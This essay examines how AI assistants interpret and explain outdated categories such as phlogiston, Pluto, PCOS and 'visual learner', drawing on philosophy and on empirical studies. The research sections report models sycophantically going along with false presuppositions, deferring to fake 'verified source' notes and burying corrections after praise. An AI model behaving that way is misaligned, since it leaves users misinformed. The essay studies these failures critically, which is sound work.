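In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn grants that a historian can often use modern terms to identify what Priestley was talking about, but he denies that this amounts to translation. Someone who follows Kitcher would replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in one sentence, with "air rich in oxygen" in another, and with nothing in a third. Priestley's readers saw the same term throughout, and it connected the parts of his argument. For example, Priestley thought that things burn well in the gas because it contains no phlogiston and can therefore absorb a lot of it. If a translator writes "oxygen" for the gas and leaves a gap for phlogiston, the sentence no longer explains why things burn well in it.

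This objection is strong if the task is to translate Priestley's book, but it matters less for the question about the mouse, where the user only needs to know which gas it was. So Kitcher's method suits a user who wants to know what happened, and Kuhn's language learning one who wants to know why Priestley believed what he did.

Another objection is that Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" as a single term and would have been surprised to learn that its reference changed from one sentence to the next. Kitcher can answer that speakers often don't know what fixes the reference of their words. A harder case is a sentence that picks out a real gas but gives a false explanation of its behavior, such as "this gas revives a flame because it is dephlogisticated air". The principle of humanity may not clearly settle what the phrase refers to there. Hindsight is also a risk, because a modern interpreter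 who already knows about oxygen can easily read it into Priestley's words.

Rival chemists argued about the same experiments, which supports Kitcher's view because it would be puzzling if they had no shared subject. Kitcher grants that the phlogiston and oxygen theories at first fitted the evidence about equally well, but holds that new results in the 1780s decided between them. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* rates his account as the most successful attempt so far to defend the view that evidence defeated phlogiston.

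Some philosophers look for continuity between old and new theories in the relations between things instead of the things themselves. Schurz and Votsis find in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* that much of the structure of the phlogiston theory survived in the oxygen theory. Losing phlogiston corresponds roughly to what chemists now call oxidation, and gaining it to reduction. An assistant can use these correspondences to explain what an old text describes, even though phlogiston itself has no modern counterpart.

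It makes sense for an assistant to choose a theory of reference case by case. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that different chemical theories may require incompatible accounts of how their terms refer. In practice, the causal theory works well for C. diff but badly for phlogiston.

### The thing, the theory or the label

An assistant needs a way to tell whether a question containing an abandoned scientific term is about a thing in the world, the theory or scheme that contained the term, or the term itself as a historical label.

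| Term | About the thing | About the theory or scheme | About the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | "What gas was dephlogisticated air?" | "Why did phlogiston leave a burning candle?" | "Where does the word 'phlogiston' come from?" |
| Planet | "How cold is the planet Pluto?" | "What made Pluto count as a planet in 1990?" | "When did astronomers stop calling Pluto a planet?" |
| *Clostridium difficile* | "How long does *Clostridium difficile* survive on a door handle?" | "Why did it belong with the other *Clostridium* species?" | "Which name should I search for in papers from 2010?" |
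| Visual learner | "What could I give a pupil who likes diagrams?" | "How are visual learners supposed to differ from auditory ones?" | "What did 'visual learner' mean in my 2005 school report?" |

A substitution test helps show whether a question is about the thing, the theory or the label. If the assistant can replace the old term with the current name or a plain description and still answer what the user asked, the question is about the thing. If an accurate answer has to begin with "according to the theory" or "under the old definition", the question is about the theory. If replacing the term would change what the user is asking, as with "Where does the word come from?", the question is about the label.

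Some questions, such as "Did phlogiston weigh anything?", could be about either the world or the theory. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so there was nothing to weigh. The theory's supporters disagreed about phlogiston's weight, and some chemists suggested it was negative because metals gain weight when they turn into calx. The assistant can give both answers in two sentences, so it doesn't need to ask which one the user meant.

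Whether an assistant should count Pluto as a planet usually depends on the date the question concerns. The assistant should answer "Mercury" when someone asks for the smallest planet today, but "Pluto" when they are checking the answers to a quiz from 1995. It can give either answer without deciding whether Pluto was "really" a planet in 1995, because it can say that astronomers counted it as one until 2006.

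For a patient, only the name of C. diff has changed. According to the review *Change of Plans*, accreditation rules now require clinical laboratories to update their reports when a name change is clinically relevant. CAP Today dates the College of American Pathologists' requirement to 2014. Patients may therefore see both the old name and the new one.

The species name still refers to the same bacterium, but the genus *Clostridium* covers fewer bacteria now that C. diff has been moved out of it. If a researcher asks for all hospital infections caused by *Clostridium* species and wants to compare the result with a study from 2010, an assistant that applies the current genus will leave out C. diff.

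"Visual learner" is the hardest of the four to interpret. A teacher who writes "my visual learners" has particular, real children in mind, who may well like diagrams. But the teacher may also mean that they belong to a fixed type and will learn more from pictures than from text. According to *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, differences between learners are real but do not justify fixed visual, auditory or kinesthetic categories. On Kitcher's approach, the phrase refers to those children when the teacher asks for a good diagram of the heart for them, but in the claim that "visual learners remember more from pictures than from text", it depends on a description that the evidence doesn't support.

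The teacher's plan for the material is a better guide to what they mean by "visual learners" than the phrase itself. Giving some pupils only pictures depends on a theory of learning styles, but giving the whole class diagrams does not. If the "visual learner" is a deaf child, the teacher has a good reason, unrelated to learning styles, to want visual material. An assistant that silently changed "visual learners" to "pupils who prefer pictures" would drop the teacher's claim about learning as well as the label. Rudolf Carnap recommended this sort of replacement for science, while P. F. Strawson suspected that it changed the subject.

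### How models handle superseded names and types

Studies of species names suggest that old names explain only a small part of what models get wrong. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available models on 100,000 photographs of organisms, asking for the name at each level of classification from phylum to species. Some of those names have changed. The green treefrog, for example, was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*. Strict marking counts the older name as an error, so the researchers added a second score that accepts any name linked to the current one in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database.

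Counting old names as correct raised the models' overall accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, went from 50.3% to 51.8%. Old names therefore account for about 1% to 5% of each model's apparent errors, and nearly all the rest are failures to identify the organism.

Even that share may be too high, because the second score also accepts some vague answers. More than 75,000 names in the database have two or more current equivalents. "Reptilia", for example, now corresponds to four separate classes, so a model that gives it for a lizard gets the point without identifying which of the four is right. But Rayeed and colleagues made the rule work in one direction only, so a model that answers "Crocodylia" for a lizard gets nothing, even though the old name "Reptilia" covered both groups.

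Models also produce retired medical codes at a similar rate. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), leading models matched phrases to codes in SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary. On average, 3% to 5% of the codes they gave were inactive in the March 2025 US release. The share was roughly the same across developers but fell below 1% when the models could use retrieved material. One likely reason is that training text seldom includes the version a code belongs to.

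Looking names up is practical for species too. In *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT use GBIF to check whether each name on a list was current or a synonym. A model also has to be able to report when no such organism exists. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* tests this with 200 invented microbe names, from the obviously fanciful "Crimson Horizon" to the convincing "Luminaricella splendens".

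An assistant can look up in a database that *Hyla cinerea* is now *Dryophytes cinereus*, but not what a teacher means by "visual learners". The most direct evidence on how assistants handle requests that use this term comes from *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, a 2025 study of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 by Richter, Spitzer and colleagues. The team presented 20 common myths about the brain and learning in four ways. The first version asked whether the myth was true. The second built it into a question a teacher might ask, such as a request for "teaching resource ideas for my visual learners". The last two added an instruction either to rely on scientific evidence or to correct unsupported assumptions. The team put each version to each model 14 times and counted an error whenever the model accepted the myth or failed to point it out.

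| Model | Direct statement | Teacher's question | With request for evidence | With request to correct assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 65% | 56% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 66% | 64% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 26% | 51% | 36% | 14% |

The models usually identified a myth as false when the researchers asked about it directly, but failed to correct it more than half the time when a teacher's question assumed it was true. Asking for scientific evidence helped much less than asking for corrections. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, found a similar weakness with 50 myths from psychology. Models accepted fewer of the myths than people do, but the wording of a user's prompt could change their answers.

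Richter and colleagues attribute the gap to sycophancy. But in the request about visual learners, the model may instead have taken the term to mean children who like pictures and supplied suitable material. The researchers accept as fact that learners have such preferences. They recorded only whether a model flagged the myth and did not assess the resources it suggested, so a useful set of diagrams for the whole class and a plan to give some pupils nothing but pictures would both count as errors.

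The study was also an easy test of the instruction to correct assumptions, because every teacher's question contained a false one. Even when the team based questions on 16 true statements about the brain, it reversed each statement first. The results therefore can't show how often the same instruction would make a model object to a sound question, a side effect that Wang and colleagues found when they tried to make models catch more false assumptions.

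## How the mismatch is put to the user, and what users take from it

An assistant may know which category a user means and still leave the user misinformed by explaining badly how that category differs from the current one. People face the same difficulty when they and a conversation partner use different terms for the same thing, and researchers have studied how they handle it.

### How people deal with a difference in terms

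Two people who discuss the same thing for a while usually settle on the same word for it, which psychologists call *lexical entrainment*. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes experiments by Brennan and Herbert Clark in which pairs of people who could not see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. When a set held several fish, the pairs needed a longer term than "fish", such as "the rainbow fish". When they went back to a set with only one fish, speakers kept the longer term about half the time, although "fish" would have been enough.

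Speakers kept an established term more often after more practice with it, and less often with a new partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that partners form a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement about how to think of an object, which they mark by using the same term. If a user and an assistant have both written "PCOS" for ten turns and the assistant switches to "PMOS" in the eleventh without explanation, it breaks the pact, and the user may reasonably think the subject has changed.

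*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined conversations in eight languages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The models moved towards the users' wording more than the users moved towards theirs, and the users adapted about as much as people do with each other. But *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that although people develop shared names with other people, and models with other models, people and models don't develop them together. An assistant that repeats "PCOS" may therefore be echoing the word without the stable agreement that a human partner would assume.

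In *accommodation*, listeners accept something they didn't know because a remark takes it for granted. The philosopher David Lewis observed in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that a missing presupposition tends to come into existence as soon as someone says something that requires it. If a colleague says, "I have to take my dog to the vet," listeners assume there is a dog without asking. They would be slower to do so for a penguin, an example from Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*.

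When a category is outdated, the user and the assistant can each accommodate the other, accepting what the other takes for granted. A user who asks which office serves their Vietnamese district assumes that the district still exists, and an assistant that just names an office leaves that assumption uncorrected. When an assistant writes "PMOS raises your risk of diabetes", the user has to accept that PMOS is a condition and guess how it relates to the one they asked about.

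### Correcting in the open or in passing

The sociologist Gail Jefferson (1983), in *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation*, distinguished two ways people correct each other's words. The person correcting either stops to deal with the word, which is an *exposed* correction, or uses a different word and carries on, which is an *embedded* one.

Brennan tested both with people who believed they were querying a computer database, while an experimenter secretly wrote the replies. If a user asked which college Aida attends, the experimenter in the embedded version answered that "the school Aida attends is Williams". In the exposed version, the experimenter first asked whether by "college" the user meant "school", waited for a yes, and then answered. Brennan recorded which word the user chose the next time.

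| | Adopted the system's word after an embedded correction | Adopted it after an exposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typed conversation | 37% | 94% |
| Spoken conversation | 58% | 88% |

The embedded figures are high, given that the system had understood the original word and users had no need to change it. Some of the effect faded when users talked about other things in between. One of Brennan's students hypothesized that people copy a computer's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. Today's assistants understand both terms, so their users may feel less pressure to switch than users did in 1996.

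Silent translation is an embedded correction. Brennan's results suggest that many users would pick up the new word from it, but they don't suggest that users would understand what had changed. This was harmless with "college" and "school", which meant the same thing in her database. But a user who copies "MASLD" from the assistant has adopted, without being told, a category with a different definition.

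A gloss and an open translation are both exposed corrections, while keeping the user's category is entrainment without correction. Brennan's exposed version was a clarifying question, so it is closest to asking. Users had to say yes to the new word, which probably helped them keep using it. A gloss requires no response, so it might well have less effect on the words they use. For PCOS that hardly matters, since the aim is for the patient to recognise "PMOS" at the clinic rather than to say it.

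### Corrections that readers miss

An assistant can include a correction and still fail to get it across. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied this with false statements from a multilingual exam benchmark, such as the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student preparing for an exam asked for related search terms, or a professor asked for papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

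The researchers labelled phrases instead of whole answers. A phrase could refute the statement explicitly ("is false"), push back indirectly ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise it, or confirm it. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers in all five languages.

When the user wanted search terms or papers, the models pushed back in 65.3% of answers. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all answers, or about 45% of those with pushback. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its answers. The praise or confirmation usually came before the objection. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers with pushback expressed it only indirectly.

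To find out what readers took from such answers, the team recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers online. Participants each read five answers of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. They rated the false statement's accuracy before and after reading, and listed search terms they would use, so that the task resembled a student's.

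Among English and German speakers, only explicitly refuting a false statement reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, they did not mark the statement as inaccurate in most of their ratings.

| | Rated the false statement inaccurate after indirect pushback | After explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German speakers | 28.6% | 43.8% |

Length is one likely reason. The answers averaged almost 47 lines, and the pushback took up two or three of them. The participants, like real students, were also looking for search terms rather than checking facts. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of blunt wording and position, so a direct correction in the first line of a short answer might do much better than 46.7%.

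Chinese speakers responded differently. Their beliefs changed significantly only after answers that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. This could reflect a preference for indirectness, but the Chinese speakers were also more educated than the other two groups. Individual reactions varied widely, and each type of answer had only about 25 readers per language if the team divided people evenly. This evidence is too weak to justify a special style for Chinese speakers, but it is a reason not to assume that the English and German pattern holds everywhere.

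### When the question takes the old category for granted

Users usually build an outdated category into a question rather than state it as a claim, and a model is less likely to challenge it there. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with the positions that four German parties took on 38 issues before the 2024 European elections. They used direct questions about whether a party held a position and loaded questions that assumed the opposite of the truth. One loaded question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, though the party supports them. Seven annotators judged whether each answer to a loaded question rejected the false assumption, went along with it, or left the matter unclear.

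| Model | Went along with it | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, twice its rate of rejecting false assumptions. When it got a fact right in all six direct attempts, it rejected the related false assumption in all three attempts for only about 53% of the loaded questions. It also did better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to how people avoid contradicting each other to save face. Models may have learned the habit from human conversation, but the experiment can't show that.

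In their companion study, Sieker and colleagues gave the same three models 1,104 questions that assumed a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84.1% of these assumptions, Llama 15.6% and Mistral 2.4%. GPT-4o probably did much better because the inventions were so blatant that a model could reject them without knowing any party's programme. It rejected 94.3% of the unlikely scenarios, such as a karaoke performance, but only 73.7% of the likely ones, such as a speech.

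Outdated categories are among the most plausible mistaken assumptions because they used to be correct. A model that objects to the assumption that there was karaoke at a party conference may not question a Vietnamese district that existed until July 2025. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2025 reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested did better than most of them but still missed many false presuppositions. Neither German study included assumptions that had once been true, so how much harder those are to detect is unknown.

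### When the old category comes from a document

Many people get their outdated categories from a document, such as a doctor's letter, a property deed or a school textbook. Official-sounding sources easily sway models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most.

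Kumar and Chopra compared this note with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Most models followed the source more than the user. To see whether the two kinds of deference work the same way inside a model, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each and removed one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. GPT-OSS showed a similar division, but it was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did.

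Training a model to disagree with users may therefore not make it more likely to disagree with documents. *Pushback in a Haystack* is consistent with this, since it found that models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend. An assistant may be least likely to mention that a category has changed when the user quotes the old one from an official letter.

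Some deference to sources is useful, however, because a model needs it to learn of changes made after its training. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether models still used correct sources well once the pattern was gone. The wrong answers in their study also differ from a doctor's 2019 letter that says "PCOS", which was correct when written. An assistant should treat such a letter as reliable evidence of the patient's diagnosis, but not of the condition's current name.

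### Being direct without telling the user they are wrong

In these experiments on false claims, the ideal answer always rejects what the user said. This doesn't apply to most outdated categories, because a person can use an old name without believing anything false, and an explicit refutation could then give them a false belief. A patient who reads "That's incorrect, PCOS is no longer a recognised condition" may conclude that the diagnosis was a mistake and stop treatment. Someone with an old diagnosis of Asperger's who reads "Asperger's doesn't exist any more" may think they have lost their entitlement to support.

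Stating the point outright and early is still valuable here too. The assistant can be as direct about a change as about an error: "Doctors renamed PCOS in 2026, and it is now called PMOS." Vague wording is worse here than in the exam questions. If an assistant writes that PCOS "is increasingly viewed as an outdated concept", the reader can't tell whether the name, the diagnosis or their own understanding is at fault.

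Some questions contain both an old name and a factual mistake, like the one about getting rid of the cysts in PCOS. The assistant should say plainly that there are no cysts to remove, and mention the new name separately. If it combines both points in one sentence about PCOS being "a misleading term", the patient may think the correction about cysts is only about the name.

An answer that corrects an outdated category often has to confirm something too. "Yes, your risk of diabetes is higher, and doctors now call the condition PMOS" contains both an affirmation and an explicit correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* considered testing this combination but dropped the idea because models rarely wrote such answers. Readers may handle the PCOS answer better than the mixed answers the paper did test, because in those the praise and the objection applied to the same statement and conflicted. Here the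 "yes" applies to the risk and the correction to the name.

Forcing a model to object more often is a poor substitute for choosing the right words. When the same team made models begin their answers with "Wait a minute", the models objected to more false statements, in some cases as often as when asked directly whether a statement was true. But some models also objected to more true statements. A model that opened every answer this way might look for a mistake in a question that only used an old name for a category.

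How much to explain also depends on who is asking. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, analysed 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that users had a worse experience when it answered below their level of expertise, especially on complex tasks. A liver specialist who asks about a 2015 trial in "NAFLD" doesn't need a paragraph on the new name. Even a patient needs the explanation only once. After that, the assistant can follow whichever term the patient uses next, since that shows which one they have settled on.

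### Making a difference in concepts visible

A note about a name isn't enough when the user and the assistant use the same word to mean different things. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) calls this *conceptual misalignment* and gives the example of a client who asks for a poster that appeals to a five-year-old. The client imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both fit the request, and the client can't easily tell from the result alone where the two interpretations differ.

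*Alignment Games* proposes a set of moves for finding and repairing such differences. They fall into three groups, which also suit outdated categories:

| What the move changes | Example from the poster | The same move with an outdated category |
|---|---|---|
| The information both sides start from | Saying that people will see the poster from across a hallway | Saying that an old Vietnamese address comes from a 2019 deed |
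| The way they reason about it | Splitting "typography" into font, weight, size and spacing | Splitting "fatty liver disease" into fat in the liver, other risk factors and alcohol |
| The interpretation itself | Ranking readability above novelty | Agreeing that "PCOS" in a comparison of studies means the 1990 criteria |

At present, users have to notice that something is wrong, guess what the system understood and find words to correct it. Subramonyam and colleagues want the system to do more of this work by stating its own reading, pointing to evidence against it and asking which matters. With an old diagnosis, an assistant might write, "I've been taking your NAFLD to mean what doctors now call MASLD, but you mentioned drinking every day, which could put you in a different category. How much do you drink?" The explanation tells the user why the question matters.

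A user and an assistant only need to agree on enough to do the task. For example, a patient and an assistant can have different ideas of what "metabolic" means and still agree on a date for a blood test.

No one has yet tested the proposal with users. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from theories of how people form concepts and illustrated it with problems that users had reported in three tools, one each for quiz writing, creative coding and essay writing. They acknowledge that the misunderstandings they infer may not have caused those problems, and that nobody knows which moves people would choose or whether the moves would save effort compared with ordinary prompting. A model's account of its own interpretation may also not match what drives its answer. For example, an assistant could say that it is using the 2019 map of Vietnam and then give the new ward.

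A patient and an assistant can't redefine MASLD the way the client and the designer can agree on what makes a poster "appealing". They can only work out which definition the patient needs. Whether the assistant should have changed the terms at all is a separate question from how well it explains the change.

### One question in four wordings

Suppose a user writes, "My textbook says there are nine planets. Which one is the smallest?" The book predates 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto.

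| Response | Wording |
|---|---|
| Keep | "Pluto is the smallest." |
| Gloss | "Pluto is the smallest of the nine in your textbook. Astronomers stopped counting it as a planet in 2006, so the smallest planet today is Mercury." |
| Open translation | "Mercury is the smallest planet today. Astronomers stopped counting Pluto, which is smaller, as a planet in 2006, so there are now eight." |
| Silent translation | "Mercury is the smallest." |

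The silent translation is true, but it is the most misleading of the four. The user has just mentioned nine planets and the assistant hasn't objected, so the user will take the answer to be about those nine. They will conclude that Mercury is smaller than Pluto, which is false under any definition of a planet, and they will still believe that there are nine planets.

Keeping the old category gives the right answer for an exercise in the textbook but leaves the user with an outdated count. The research on authority also suggests the assistant would give this answer, because the user cites a textbook.

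The gloss and the open translation both state the change outright in two sentences, so a reader is unlikely to miss it. But someone who reads only the first sentence will learn something different from each. A pupil working through the book's exercises should get the gloss. If nothing suggests that the user is doing those exercises, the open translation is safer, because the user asked in the present tense and a hasty reader will still get the current answer.

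Either approach is easy to get wrong. "Great question! Pluto is traditionally considered the smallest planet, although its status has been the subject of some debate" contains praise, a confirmation and indirect pushback, in the order models tend to use. It never mentions Mercury, and a reader could still believe there are nine planets after reading it.

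## When recasting a request helps and when it oversteps

An assistant can be wrong to change a user's terms even if it explains the change clearly. Suppose a man asks it to correct the spelling in a letter that mentions "my Asperger's", and it replaces those words with "my autism spectrum disorder" and adds an accurate note about DSM-5. He only wanted help with spelling, but the letter now describes him in terms he didn't choose. If he had asked which support services he could apply for, the same change might have been just what he needed.

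### What developers' rules imply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave. The principles discussed here cover how to read a request, how far to respect the user's choices and when to act without asking. None specifically addresses outdated categories, so applying them here takes some interpretation.

OpenAI issued a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the revision because models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. That gives a model some licence to look past a user's exact words.

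The Spec also limits how far a model may recast a request. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against both following instructions only literally and "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise something the user would want to consider, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made.

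Someone who asks about NAFLD might well prefer the current definition, MASLD, if they knew about it. Under this passage, an assistant can tell them about MASLD, but it can't proceed as if they had asked for it. This favours a gloss or an open translation over a silent one.

OpenAI also sorts its default rules by how easily a user can change them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user can change a default about tone or style just through the way they write. Defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". The article predates the October revision, but Mowshowitz found the same two levels there.

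When only the name of an outdated category has changed, as with PCOS, the choice of name is nearly a matter of style, and a user who keeps writing "PCOS" has made that choice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in the October revision so that style would depend more on users' preferences. If a category's boundary has moved, the choice of category affects which answer is correct. A user's old vocabulary shouldn't by itself lead the assistant to report nine planets as the current number, although the user can still ask for the count as of 1995.

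By contrast, under a new part of the Spec, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model should adjust to memories and earlier conversations without overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. It does no harm for an assistant to silently skip the definition of triglycerides because it remembers that the user is a nurse. But if it remembers that a user drinks heavily and silently answers a question about NAFLD as if it were about MetALD, the user can't tell why the answer disagrees with leaflets on NAFLD. The category is surely one of the details of the request, so the rule against overriding those details should take priority here.

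Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care, one of the Spec's five core values, as involving following the relevant social and professional norms. These norms differ by occupation. A medical coder has to use the current codes, while an archivist has to preserve the original wording, so care means translating outdated categories for the coder and keeping them for the archivist.

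In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", help people on their own terms and stay within the scope of the task. They also want Claude to prefer neutral words to loaded ones. That preference applies to Claude's own wording, so it gives Claude a reason to avoid an offensive old diagnosis in its own sentences but doesn't permit it to remove one from a document that a user has asked it to copy.

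The constitution also lets Claude answer using outdated categories. Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, provided the context makes the framework clear. Similarly, it can honestly tell a pupil that Pluto is the smallest planet "in your 1995 textbook". Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct, which includes honesty, above helpfulness, so Claude shouldn't hide that a category has changed to make an answer smoother.

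Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document focused on keeping humans in control, which Microsoft intends as a guide for its models from 2027. Human control doesn't settle which name an assistant should use in conversation, but it matters more once a model can edit files or submit forms, because people can't control a change they don't know about.

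All three developers would probably object to silent translation in most cases, but their principles don't settle the harder ones. For example, "Be faithful to the user's intent" supports keeping "my Asperger's" in a letter to a friend, but it might also support adding the current term to an application for benefits. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the rules are better evidence of what developers want than of how their models behave.

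### Improving a concept or changing the subject

Every rule about respecting a user's intent depends on being able to tell whether an assistant has answered the user's question or a different one. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, a procedure for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. One of his examples is "fish", which in everyday speech once covered most animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, and could then say much more about all the animals it covers. Carnap wanted a replacement to be exact, fruitful in this way, and as simple as those aims allow. It also had to be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses, though it could differ considerably.

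P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. Someone puzzled by the everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and a replacement won't help. Strawson compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool.

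Suppose a woman writes to an assistant, "My great-grandfather came home from the First World War with shell shock. Could doctors help him today?" Army doctors gave that diagnosis to soldiers who trembled, lost their speech or broke down, and some initially blamed physical damage from exploding shells. Doctors today would diagnose some of these men with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and others with brain injury or something else. Carnap's approach suits her question. Researchers have tested today's treatments on people with today's diagnoses, so the assistant can't say much about the treatments without using those categories.

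Suppose she asks instead, "Why was he so ashamed of having shell shock?" The criteria for PTSD don't help answer this, because his shame depended on what people around him thought shell shock was, and many of them suspected cowardice. An assistant that answered with a paragraph on the stigma of PTSD would make the mistake that worried Strawson. Carnap could accept this, since he recommended explication only for particular purposes. He and Strawson disagree less about these two questions than their exchange suggests, but an assistant still has to work out the user's purpose.

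Sally Haslanger's *What Good Are Our Intuitions?* (2006) offers a way to tell whether a revised concept keeps to the topic. It separates the concept people think they are using from the one their practice actually follows. A school that sends letters to "parents" may define the word as mothers and fathers, yet in practice it writes to whoever looks after the child. If it changes the word to "caregivers", it describes its practice better without changing the subject. Haslanger also asks which concept would best serve people's purposes, and argues that a revision can be faithful to those purposes even if it departs from the usual definition.

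Shell shock fits this account up to a point. The name implied an injury from explosions, but doctors also gave it to men who had been nowhere near one. If the purpose was to identify soldiers whom the war had made ill, PTSD serves that purpose for many of them. But the British army also used the diagnosis to decide who qualified for a wound stripe and a pension. From 1916 it marked some cases "W" for wounded and others "S" for sick, and only men marked "W" qualified. PTSD has no equivalent division. An assistant using Haslanger's approach would therefore handle a question about treatment differently from one about the family's missing pension.

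Herman Cappelen doubts that concepts have purposes definite enough to settle such matters. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that two people can talk about the same topic even if their words cover slightly different cases, and he points to how freely people report each other's remarks in different words. If the assistant replies that doctors could treat her great-grandfather's PTSD, the woman can tell her mother, "They could have helped with his shell shock", and nobody would accuse her of misreporting it. But readers would object if a historian wrote that the army had diagnosed thousands of men with PTSD in 1917, because that diagnosis did not yet exist.

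That suggests a practical test for an assistant, which is whether the user could pass on the answer in their own terms without misleading anyone. The assistant can apply this test without a theory of what the category was for. The weakness is that it has to judge what counts as misleading, and Cappelen gives no formula for how much a meaning can change before the topic changes too.

The assistant can answer the woman without settling any of this. It can write, "Today, doctors would probably diagnose PTSD in many of the men who had shell shock, though some had brain injuries", and then describe the treatments for both. She can then see where the old category and the new ones differ, and object if the reply has missed her point. She couldn't do that if the assistant translated her term without telling her. Carnap's scientists likewise publish their definitions, so their readers know what each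 new term replaces.

### Who chooses the category

People have some authority over how others describe them. A man who writes "my Asperger's" knows better than any assistant what he wants to call his condition, and he doesn't have to defend the classification to anyone. His authority over the name doesn't extend to every fact about him, such as whether he qualifies for a benefit.

Another reason for caution is that a new label may affect how a user thinks and behaves, even if the assistant means only to update a term. Ian Hacking's *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995) argues that people, unlike quarks, respond to how others classify them, and may then change so much that experts have to revise the classification. Hacking studied multiple personality, a very rare diagnosis before the 1970s. As therapists and television made it familiar, thousands of people received it, and they reported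 many more personalities than earlier patients had.

But keeping an old label can have the same kind of effect. A girl whose teachers and homework assistant all call her a "visual learner" may give up on books. Hacking's argument applies to old and new categories alike. It is a reason to take more care with labels for people than with labels for bacteria, and to be especially wary of adding one the user didn't bring up.

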